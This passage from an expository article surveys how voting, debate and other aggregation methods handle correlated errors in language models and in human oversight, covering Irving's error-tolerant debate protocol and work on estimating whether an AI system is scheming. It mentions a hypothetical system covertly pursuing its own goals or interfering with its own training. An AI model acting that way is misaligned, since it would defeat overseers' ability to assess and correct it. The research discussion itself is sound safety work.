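The puzzle suits voting unusually well. Every step has exactly one right answer under the given strategy, and a program can check whether two answers match. The steps resemble one another, and the error rate hardly changed as the number of disks grew. The main condition Meyerson and colleagues set for their method is, in effect, that the right answer be the most common answer on every step.

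Before the full run, they gave the model the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and it got no step wrong both times. They took this as evidence that its errors were sufficiently independent. But a sample of this size can't rule out that the model is systematically wrong on up to about three steps in 10,000, or about 300 in the whole puzzle, any of which could have ruined the result. The full run is much stronger evidence than the trial, but only for this model and this puzzle.

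Even here, the errors were not fully independent. If every step had been equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. They were both wrong on many more when Meyerson and colleagues accepted long responses and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those responses hardly changed the overall error rate but greatly reduced these double errors.

Step 10,241 took 18 votes. The smallest disk had just moved, so the model had to make the only legal move that didn't involve it, putting disk 2 on disk 13. The position listed each peg's disks from bottom to top. In the wrong responses, the model mistook the first disk listed, disk 14, for the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. Disk 13 came first in the new position's list in some of these responses and last in others. Votes had to match in both the move and the position, so this one misreading counted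 as two rival answers, though a vote on the move alone would have counted them together.

A preliminary experiment came closer to a tree of subquestions, and its prompt no longer included the strategy. GPT-4.1 mini split a multiplication into smaller problems, solved them and combined the results, with votes at each stage. With enough votes, it multiplied five-digit numbers without error and six-digit numbers with 95% accuracy. These problems also have a single right answer, so the experiment doesn't show that a vote can choose a good way to divide a question that people would find hard to judge.

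### A shorter puzzle on which the same vote fails

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, applied the same voting rule to a much shorter puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue pieces stand at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them, and the player must swap them by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. They again gave the model the strategy, asked for one move at a time, and required a lead of three votes.

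With 11 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes 143 moves, and voting raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 14% to 76%. With 12 pieces on each side, it takes 168 moves, and voting raised the success rate from 0% to only 16%. The voting rule that worked for a million moves of one puzzle usually failed within 168 moves of another. The comparison is not exact, because the experiments used different models and Pushkin and Abbé did not discard suspicious responses. They consider it unclear whether discarding them would help when a model is confident in a wrong answer.

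On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini was wrong no more than 8% of the time on any step. On Checkers Jumping it made almost no errors on most steps, but with 12 or more pieces a side it was wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. Requiring a larger lead makes voting less accurate on such steps. If a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, the right answer wins 23% of the time with a required lead of three votes, and less than 2% of the time with a lead of ten.

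Most of the errors in Checkers Jumping came from copying the board, not from choosing a move. On its hardest steps, o4-mini tended to omit one piece from a long row of red ones, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one to a long row of blue ones. The disks in the Tower of Hanoi have different numbers, which probably makes them easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but did not test this.

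Different models mostly had different hard steps, which suggests that a mixed panel could get past them, but this may not apply to other tasks. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) compared 14 systems that choose actions quickly, and counted cases where a system had every relevant fact right but still chose the wrong action. All 14 made this error in the same 141 situations. If each system's errors had fallen at random among comparable situations, no such overlap would be expected. GPT-6.1, which deliberates before acting, was right 88% of the time overall but only 40% in those 141 situations.

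### Errors in unknown places

Researchers can find the hard steps of a puzzle because they know the right moves, but when people answer subquestions, there may be nobody who knows which answers are wrong. This problem affects *debate*, a method of supervising AI in which two systems argue about a claim before a human judge. In some versions, the claim is the root of a tree of subquestions, and the debaters follow only the branch they disagree about until they reach a subquestion that a person can answer.

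Debate therefore saves people from going through the whole tree, but at best it gives the result the whole tree would have given. That result may be wrong if people's answers contain systematic errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause such errors.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute proposed a debate that tolerates some of these errors. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Christiano instead used ε for the chance of failure on each question.

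In Irving's protocol, one debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and her opponent, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob may mark any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of the total. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. With perfect play on both sides, Alice wins only if her argument survives every such replacement.

Suppose people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. Bob could then mark exactly those questions and put in the correct answers. An argument that holds whatever Bob does also holds in this case, so its conclusion would also follow if people had made no mistakes.

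Under this protocol, Alice can lose even when every original answer is correct. Suppose the total consists of the 50 subquestions in the earlier tree and ε is 2%, so Bob can replace one answer. Alice then loses every time, because her argument needs all 50 answers. She does better with five separate lines of argument, each resting on ten subanswers, if any three lines are enough to establish the claim. Bob would then have to replace three answers to defeat her.

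Irving points out that the protocol is incomplete until someone specifies which distribution of questions ε refers to. It could be the questions people normally face or the questions trained debaters end up asking, which may be very different. If the debaters' questions are all of a kind that makes up one in a thousand of the questions people normally face, people could get every question of that kind wrong and still be right on 99.9% of the questions they normally face.

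Researchers can see which questions trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly. That may be risky if one debater gains from finding questions that people get wrong. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on Irving's post, noted that tiredness tends to produce fairly random mistakes, while manipulation can produce predictable ones in a chosen direction.

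Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked how anyone could choose ε or test it by experiment, since many of the questions that matter have no known answers to check people's answers against. In an analogy he offered, the people are replaced by an oracle that can tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so if Bob can choose his set after seeing the claim, he can replace every relevant answer. Alice can then win only if she can prove her case without the oracle.

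Irving replied that there are roughly two ways to choose ε. The first is to put more effort into some of the questions, for example by giving a team of experts more time, and to compare the resulting answers with the ordinary ones. This requires knowing the distribution of questions, which he admitted is hard. It would also miss any mistakes that the experts share with the people they are checking. The second is to raise ε until the debate no longer produces useful work, and then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this "isn't amazing". It sets ε near the highest value at which the debate is still useful, and people may be wrong more often than that. He did not address the analogy with the oracle in his reply.

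The protocol is also hard to run. Bob's set of marked questions would be far too large to write down, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob and asking it about each question as it comes up. Random checks would show whether the copy rejects too many questions. But the copy would need much of its strategy worked out in advance. Irving does not know how to let it decide gradually, because different branches of the tree can contain overlapping questions.

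### Evidence that shares an assumption

Irving's protocol deals with wrong subanswers. A tree can also fail when each subanswer is reasonable, if whoever combines them misjudges how they depend on one another. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that no existing method of oversight by decomposition solves this problem satisfactorily. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, and Irving is a coauthor.

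They consider a plan in which AI agents take over research into making later AI systems safe. The research would end in an estimate of the probability that the next system is *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals of its own. People can't check the estimate by waiting to see what the system does, because a dangerous system might cause serious harm first. People could instead divide the assessment into subquestions, such as how relevant a certain experiment is to the new system.

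Some of these subquestions would still require difficult judgements on which experts disagree. Bowkis and colleagues think decomposition remains useful if each subquestion is easier to judge than the whole question, but they think it is unclear how far this is true of safety research.

Combining the subanswers is even harder. A debate usually breaks a claim into a deductive argument, so the claim follows if every part is true. But in a safety assessment, each subanswer is a probability, and the overall estimate depends on how the uncertainties are related.

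They illustrate this with ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but may all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. To put numbers on the example, suppose the probability of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper, taken alone, divides the odds of scheming by three. If the papers are independent, ten of them reduce the probability to about 0.002%. Now suppose that after reading them all, there is still a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers provide no evidence. The probability of scheming is then at least 10% × 50% = 5%, about 3,000 times higher than if the papers were independent.

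Voting on the subquestions does not correct this mistake. More reviewers could make the estimate for each paper more precise, but the ten estimates would still depend on the same theory.

Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of dependence. AI agents may share weights, training data and training methods, human reviewers may share biases, and studies may share assumptions and techniques. Some dependence is easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique, but several papers may be jointly dependent even when no two of them are correlated. Dependence can also change suddenly. If a new system learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

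They expect research by AI agents to be more correlated than research by people, but they argue for this without measuring it. Kohli's finding that nine models provided about two effective votes is consistent with their expectation, but it comes from short questions with known answers and may not apply well to research papers.

One possible remedy is to base the assessment on a few key papers chosen by an agent, which makes the evidence easier to combine but makes the result depend on the agent's choice. Another is to use Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Engineers have proposed these for other safety assessments, but a network can include only connections someone has thought of.

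Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that are easier for people to check. A second agent would use the new studies to predict the original research's conclusions, and the score would depend on how accurate its predictions were. This would reduce the number of correlated results that people have to combine. But if the original papers share a mistake, new studies that reproduce it would score better than studies that correct it.

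## Ways to make errors less shared

Suppose nine people answer a yes-or-no question and seven of them say yes. A rule that uses only their votes has to return the same answer whether the truth is yes or no, so it is wrong in one of the two cases. The same problem applies to a long record of votes. Suppose a rule answers 80% of a thousand such questions correctly. If the truth were reversed on every question but the votes stayed the same, the rule would give the same answers and be right 20% of the time.

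Any such rule therefore assumes something about the voters, usually that most of them are right. That is reasonable over many questions, but it fails on those where errors are systematic. When Kohli's nine models all gave the same label to an MNLI item, they were right 290 times and wrong 29 times. The votes were unanimous in both groups, so no way of counting them can accept the 290 and reject the 29, except by happening to favour certain labels. A remedy has to change the answers or add information that the votes don't contain. The voters' confidence is one source of such information, but weighting votes by it helped little in Althoubi's experiment.

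### Spreading the votes and moving the modal answer

The easiest way to change a model's answers is to raise its *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its choices are. At temperature *T*, the program raises each option's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model answers with a single letter, choosing one wrong option 60% of the time, the right option 30% and another wrong option 10%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes these to about 47%, 33% and 19%. The options keep the same ranking from most to least likely at any temperature, so the same wrong option still wins a large vote.

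When a model reasons before it answers, several lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer, so raising the temperature can change which answer is most common, for better or worse. Suppose the model follows one line 60% of the time and gets a wrong answer, and follows two others 20% of the time each and gets the right one. If it chooses between the three in a single step, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reduces the first line to 46%, and the right answer leads with 54%. If the first line were correct and the other two led to the same wrong answer, the same change would make the vote fail. When Kohli made the models' answers more random, the average correlation between their errors hardly changed.

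Even a large fall in correlation does not prove that voters share fewer systematic errors. In the earlier mixture, a voter is right with probability 0.9 on 75% of questions and 0.1 on the rest. If voters toss a coin half the time instead of answering, their accuracy becomes 0.7 on the first group and 0.3 on the second. The error correlation falls from 0.57 to 0.125, and the limit on the effective number of votes rises from 1.8 to 8. But a single answer is now right 60% of the time instead of 70%, and a very large vote is still right 75% of the time because it fails on the same questions as before. The modal-hit rate, the share of questions whose most common answer is correct, is a better test of a remedy.

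### Rewording, reordering and splitting the question

Asking a question in several wordings can turn an error that depends on one wording into a random error. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 20% of the time under one wording and 80% of the time under three others. A large vote that uses only the first wording fails, but one spread evenly over all four succeeds, because 65% of its answers are right. If the model is instead right 20% of the time under three wordings and 80% under the fourth, only 35% of the answers in the mixed vote are right, and the vote fails. Rewording helps only when the model understands most of the wordings, and it doesn't correct a misconception that appears under all of them.

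Rewording the prompt hardly changed the correlation between Kohli's models either, so most of their shared errors probably didn't depend on the prompt. In a study by Simmons and colleagues, football fans did lose their bias when they estimated a margin instead of choosing a side, but this changed the task as well as the wording.

Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question can cancel a preference for certain positions if the vote combines orders that put every option in every position equally often. But a wrong option with attractive content remains attractive in any position. Ding's experiment showed that a new order often changes the winner, but it did not show that the vote moves to the right answer.

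A hard question can also be split into subquestions in more than one useful way. In the earlier tree of 50 subanswers, scattered systematic errors limited the chance of a correct root to 36%, however many votes each subquestion received. Suppose the same question is split in seven ways, each with this 36% chance, and the final answer is a number, so wrong roots almost never match. If the seven trees fail independently, a vote over their roots is right 81% of the time, because two correct roots are enough to win. With three trees, the vote is right 45% of the time.

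This calculation depends heavily on the trees failing independently. One misunderstood tax rule could affect every split that involves the tax. If the original question is yes-or-no, all wrong roots also give the same answer, so voting over trees that are usually wrong would make a wrong result more likely.

### Methods with opposite weaknesses

Deliberately different methods can, in theory, do better than independent ones. In Eckhardt and Lee's model of programs that fail together, each input is equally hard for everyone who might write a program. Littlewood and Miller (1989) let the difficulty depend on the method, such as the programming language or the kind of testing that a team has to use. Let $q_A(x)$ be the probability that a program written by method A fails on input *x*, and $q_B(x)$ the same for method B. If two teams work separately, one with each method, the probability that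 both programs fail on a random input is

$$\mathbb{E}[q_A q_B] = \bar q_A\,\bar q_B + \operatorname{Cov}(q_A, q_B).$$

When both teams use the same method, the covariance is Eckhardt and Lee's variance of difficulty, which can't be negative. When they use different methods, the covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Joint failures are then rarer than they would be if failures were independent.

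For example, suppose a program written by method A fails with probability 1% on half the inputs and 19% on the other half, and a program written by method B does the reverse. Each fails 10% of the time overall. Two programs written by method A fail together on 1.81% of inputs, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. A program written by method A and one written by method B fail together on only 0.19%.

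That last figure matters for a system that is safe as long as either program works, such as one with two programs that can each shut down a reactor. The gain is smaller in a majority vote of three. Two programs by method A and one by method B give a wrong majority on 2.2% of inputs, compared with 4.7% for three programs by method A and 2.8% for three independent ones. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to divide methods among programs in certain systems that need only one working version. They found no simple rule for two-out-of-three voting that avoided assumptions nobody could check in practice.

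Engineers have used deliberately different methods in real systems, including the Airbus A320's flight controls, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity*. The model shows only that programs written with such methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. To find out whether two particular methods achieve this, someone would have to write many programs with each and compare where they fail.

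One could apply the idea to a language model by having it use algebra for half the samples and write a program for the other half. On a two-option question, a large vote over the combined samples is right if the two methods' accuracies on that question sum to more than 100%. Suppose algebra is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 30% on the rest, and programming is the reverse. A large vote with either method alone gets half the questions right. The combined samples are right 62.5% of the time on every question, so the vote's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of samples grows.

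But if each method is right only 3% of the time on the questions that don't suit it, the combined samples are right 49% of the time on every question, and the accuracy of a large vote approaches zero. Combining methods with opposite weaknesses therefore helps only if the weaker method on each question is still right often enough.

### Surprisingly popular answers

Voters often know something about how others will answer, and a voting rule can use this knowledge. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people to give their own answer and to predict how others would vote. They then chose the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that received more votes than people had predicted.

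One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, probably because it is a large and historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who answered yes expected almost everyone to agree, and those who answered no expected to be in the minority, so the average prediction for yes was very high. The actual vote for yes fell short of that prediction, so the rule chose no.

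Prelec and colleagues also constructed an idealised comparison with a second question, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). The voters reason perfectly from what they know.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer no | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes expected if yes is true | 95% | 67% |
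| Yes votes expected if no is true | 67% | 17% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence levels but opposite correct answers, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. The predictions do differ, with "yes" receiving fewer votes than predicted on the first question and more than predicted on the second.

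To see why this works, let $v_Y$ be the share of people who would vote yes if yes were true, and $v_N$ the share if no were true. A voter who thinks yes has probability *c* should predict a share of

$$c\,v_Y + (1-c)\,v_N,$$

which lies between the two. The actual share is close to $v_Y$ or $v_N$, depending on which answer is true. If $v_Y$ is larger than $v_N$, the yes vote exceeds the average prediction when yes is true and falls below it when no is true.

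The rule thus requires that an answer attract more votes when it is true than when it is false, which is a weaker condition than a correct majority. It also requires voters to know roughly how people would vote in each case. Suppose 60% of people say Philadelphia is the capital and predict that 60% will say so, while the other 40% wrongly assume that most people know it is Harrisburg and predict 20%. The average prediction is 44%, so Philadelphia is surprisingly popular and the rule repeats the majority's mistake. The rule also fails when misleading evidence, such as a forged document, persuades more people than anyone expected and so makes the false answer surprisingly popular.

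Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, and it made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general-knowledge questions. On the 290 items for which they measured confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote.

Their study of art prices shows one kind of shared error that the method removes. Professionals know that expensive works are rare, and each allows for this when judging an unfamiliar piece. A vote therefore counts that fact once for every voter. The average professional recognised a $100,000 work as costing more than $30,000 about 30% of the time, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule needed only about a quarter of the votes to classify a work as expensive.

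Predictions become harder to collect as the number of possible answers grows. If people rank five options, a full prediction covers 120 possible rankings. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) therefore introduces a version that works with partial votes and predictions.

*On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) tested a related idea on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Choosing "surprisingly likely" responses improved accuracy by up to 24 percentage points overall, though it did not help in every case. This method applies the principle to the text of a single model's responses, so it doesn't test whether models can vote and predict one another's votes.

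Such a test might well be hard to pass with samples from one model. The method requires some voters to know the right answer and also to know that others will miss it. Repeated samples come from the same network with the same prompt, so this knowledge would have to appear in some responses and not in others.

### Counting dependent voters as fewer votes

A voting rule can account for which voters tend to err together. Suppose five models are each right 70% of the time on two-option questions, but three of them are copies that always give the same answer. The copies decide every majority vote, so the majority's answer is right 70% of the time. Counting the copies as one voter leaves three independent votes and raises accuracy to 78.4%.

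For numerical estimates there is an exact version of this correction. If Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances of the estimators' errors and **1** is a column of ones, the weights that give an average with the smallest variance are

$$w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}.$$

Suppose three forecasters are equally accurate, the first two have an error correlation of 0.8, and the third's errors are unrelated to theirs. The weights that minimize the variance of the average's error are about 26%, 26% and 47%. That variance is 47% of a single forecaster's, slightly below the 51% for a plain average. These weights do not reduce a bias that all three share.

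Estimating how voters' errors depend on each other requires questions with known answers, and the estimate applies to new questions only if the dependence stays the same. There is also a lot to estimate, since even nine voters have 36 pairwise correlations. Without known answers, one can see how often two voters agree but not how often they are wrong together. A method then has to rely on assumptions, for example that most voters are better than chance and that models from different families err independently given the correct answer. If models from different families share a misconception, such a method would count their agreement as evidence that the answer is right.

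Kohli's correlation-weighted vote helped on one task but lowered accuracy on another. No set of weights can correct the result when every voter gives the same wrong answer.

### Discussion among models

Models can also read one another's answers and revise their own. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested whether this helps, using teams of up to 30 agents, mostly copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice. When revising, it saw other agents' answers in the debate condition, only its own previous answer in the self-correction condition, and answers to unrelated questions in the placebo condition.

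Debate was never clearly better than self-correction, and the two were equivalent to within five percentage points on all three tests. On GSM-Hard, a set of math problems with large numbers, accuracy rose from about 10% to 28% with self-correction and 26% with debate. Most of the gain therefore came from looking at the problem again rather than from reading other answers. Debate also used 10 to 45 times as much input text per effective agent.

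Debate made the answers more alike. On GSM-Hard, 30 debating agents produced the equivalent of 1.8 equally common answers, compared with about six under self-correction. Mixing Qwen, Llama and Ministral models raised the estimated limit for debating teams from 1.8 to 2.9 on GSM-Hard and from 1.2 to 1.9 on MMLU-Hard, a set of multiple-choice questions. Mixing models was the only change Bertalanič and Fortuna tested that raised the limit within debate.

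These numbers measure how varied the answers are, not how accurate, so agents that are always right would also score 1. Bertalanič and Fortuna write that independent sampling has no correlation by construction. But their estimate for independent samples on MMLU-Hard implies a limit of only 1.1 effective answers, because the samples are independent only given the question.

Their mathematical model helps explain why discussion changes the results of votes so little. In each round, agents who hold the most common answer keep it, and each of the others may switch to it. Suppose six of ten agents hold the wrong answer and each of the other four has an even chance of switching each time. After two rounds, on average only one agent still has the right answer. If the six had been right, the same process would have corrected most of the others. In both cases the vote returns the answer that was ahead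 at the start, with a larger majority.

Real agents sometimes leave the majority, so discussion can correct slips that an agent recognises on a second look. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof by Estornell and Liu that debate can lock in a wrong answer when the models' errors are highly correlated. It also cites Choi and colleagues, who found no significant difference in accuracy between debate and independent answers when both were combined the same way.

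### Overturning a wrong majority

A minority answer is sometimes correct and better reasoned. He et al. had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debate 1,754 questions from six tests. The final vote was two to one on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of them. Always choosing its answer would have been wrong on the other 511, so they trained a small classifier to decide when to choose it.

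The classifier used 22 features of the debate, such as whether the lone model kept its answer, whether it gave new arguments and how often the others endorsed its reasoning. It overturned 48 majority answers, 39 of them correctly, and raised overall accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. When GPT-4o judged the same debates, it overturned 70 majority answers correctly and 94 wrongly, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The arguments that had swayed the majority apparently swayed GPT-4o too, despite its knowledge of the subject.

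The classifier's gain is uncertain. He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each test using the same predictions they then scored, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. A single threshold for all six tests gave a gain of 1.1 points. Their count of wrong reversals may be too high, which would understate the benefit. They appear to have counted the majority as right in every split where the minority was wrong, but both could be wrong on many of these questions. If the majority had been right in all 511 such cases, unanimous answers would have been right only 74% of the time, no more often than two-to-one majorities.

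*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that divides each response into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, forming a tree that branches where the responses differ. At each branch, an auditing model receives the shared reasoning so far and the next few steps on each side, then picks the side whose reasoning is better supported. Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on problems with known answers so that it would not simply follow the branch that more responses took.

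With small Llama and Qwen models, auditing beat majority voting by an average of 3.2 percentage points across four tests and four ways of organising the agents. On GSM8K problems where a minority was right and the majority wrong, auditing found the right answer 65% of the time, compared with 7% for a model that judged whole responses. It also overturned 2.7% of correct majorities. At these rates, auditing raises accuracy only if problems with a correct minority are more than about 4% as common as problems with a correct majority. Qwen-7B's majority was already right on about 93% of GSM8K problems, and auditing added 0.4 to 0.7 points.

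Auditing can correct a popular mistake if at least one response avoids it and the auditor can recognise the better reasoning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that auditing helps little when every response follows the same faulty reasoning. In the experiment by He and colleagues, judging every split vote perfectly would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3% but left the remaining errors uncorrected.

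### Replacing one vote with a checker's

A cheaper remedy is to let a different model cast one of the votes. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (Shu, 2026) replaced one of seven answers from the same model with a checker's verdict. The main analysis marked each vote as right or wrong, so all wrong votes counted together. One replacement could therefore change the outcome only if the original vote was four to three.

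Let *r* be the share of these close votes in which the majority is wrong. Let $a_3$ be the checker's accuracy when three of the seven votes are right, and $a_4$ its accuracy when four are right. If the replaced vote is chosen at random, the average change in accuracy on close votes is

$$G = \frac47\Bigl[r\,a_3 - (1-r)(1-a_4)\Bigr].$$

The first term covers wrong majorities that the checker corrects. A correction requires replacing one of the four wrong votes, which happens four times in seven. The second term covers correct majorities that the checker overturns, which requires replacing one of the four right votes. If the checker is equally accurate in both cases, the change is positive only when that accuracy exceeds 1 − *r*, the share of close votes that the majority already gets right.

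Shu tested four combinations of models. The last column of the table shows the change averaged over all the votes, including those that were not close.

| Voting model and task | Checker | Checker's accuracy, all votes | Checker's accuracy, close votes | Change on close votes (points) | Change overall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, mathematics | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86% | 86% | +24.2 | +2.5 |
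| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mathematics | GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 55% | −11.2 | −1.5 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code, programming | GPT-4.1-mini | 87% | 36% | −24.5 | −1.4 |
| Doubao-1.5-lite, programming | GPT-5.4 | 99% | 97% | +17.5 | +2.6 |

When GPT-4o-mini checked DeepSeek, it was right on 55% of the close votes, but DeepSeek's majority was already right on 75%. In the third combination, the checker was about as accurate as the voting model overall but much worse on close votes. This result is tentative because it comes from only 14 close votes on nine problems. It still illustrates why a checker's overall accuracy is a poor guide. Close votes occur on problems that divide the voting model, and those problems may be hard for the checker too.

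Getting another answer from the voting model didn't help in this analysis. GPT-4o-mini's extra answers were right 65% of the time overall but only 44% on close votes, as expected on problems where its answers are almost evenly split. Asking it to act as a meticulous checker at a low temperature left its accuracy at about 64%. Taking the majority of 17 other answers did no better.

Ordinary voting, which counts each answer separately, made a weak checker much less harmful. When Shu repeated the mathematics analysis this way, the loss shrank from 11.2 points to 0.9, and the remaining loss could be due to chance. A weak checker's wrong answer was usually one that no voter had given, so it couldn't win. This protection disappears on yes-or-no subquestions, because they have only one possible wrong answer.

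However accurate a single checker is, its one vote also can't overturn a wrong majority of five or more out of seven. On the mathematics problems, DeepSeek was right 86% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini's individual answers were right 64% of the time and voting barely improved on that. Replacing one of GPT-4o-mini's seven votes with DeepSeek's raised accuracy by 2.5 points, whereas using DeepSeek's answer alone would have raised it by about 22.
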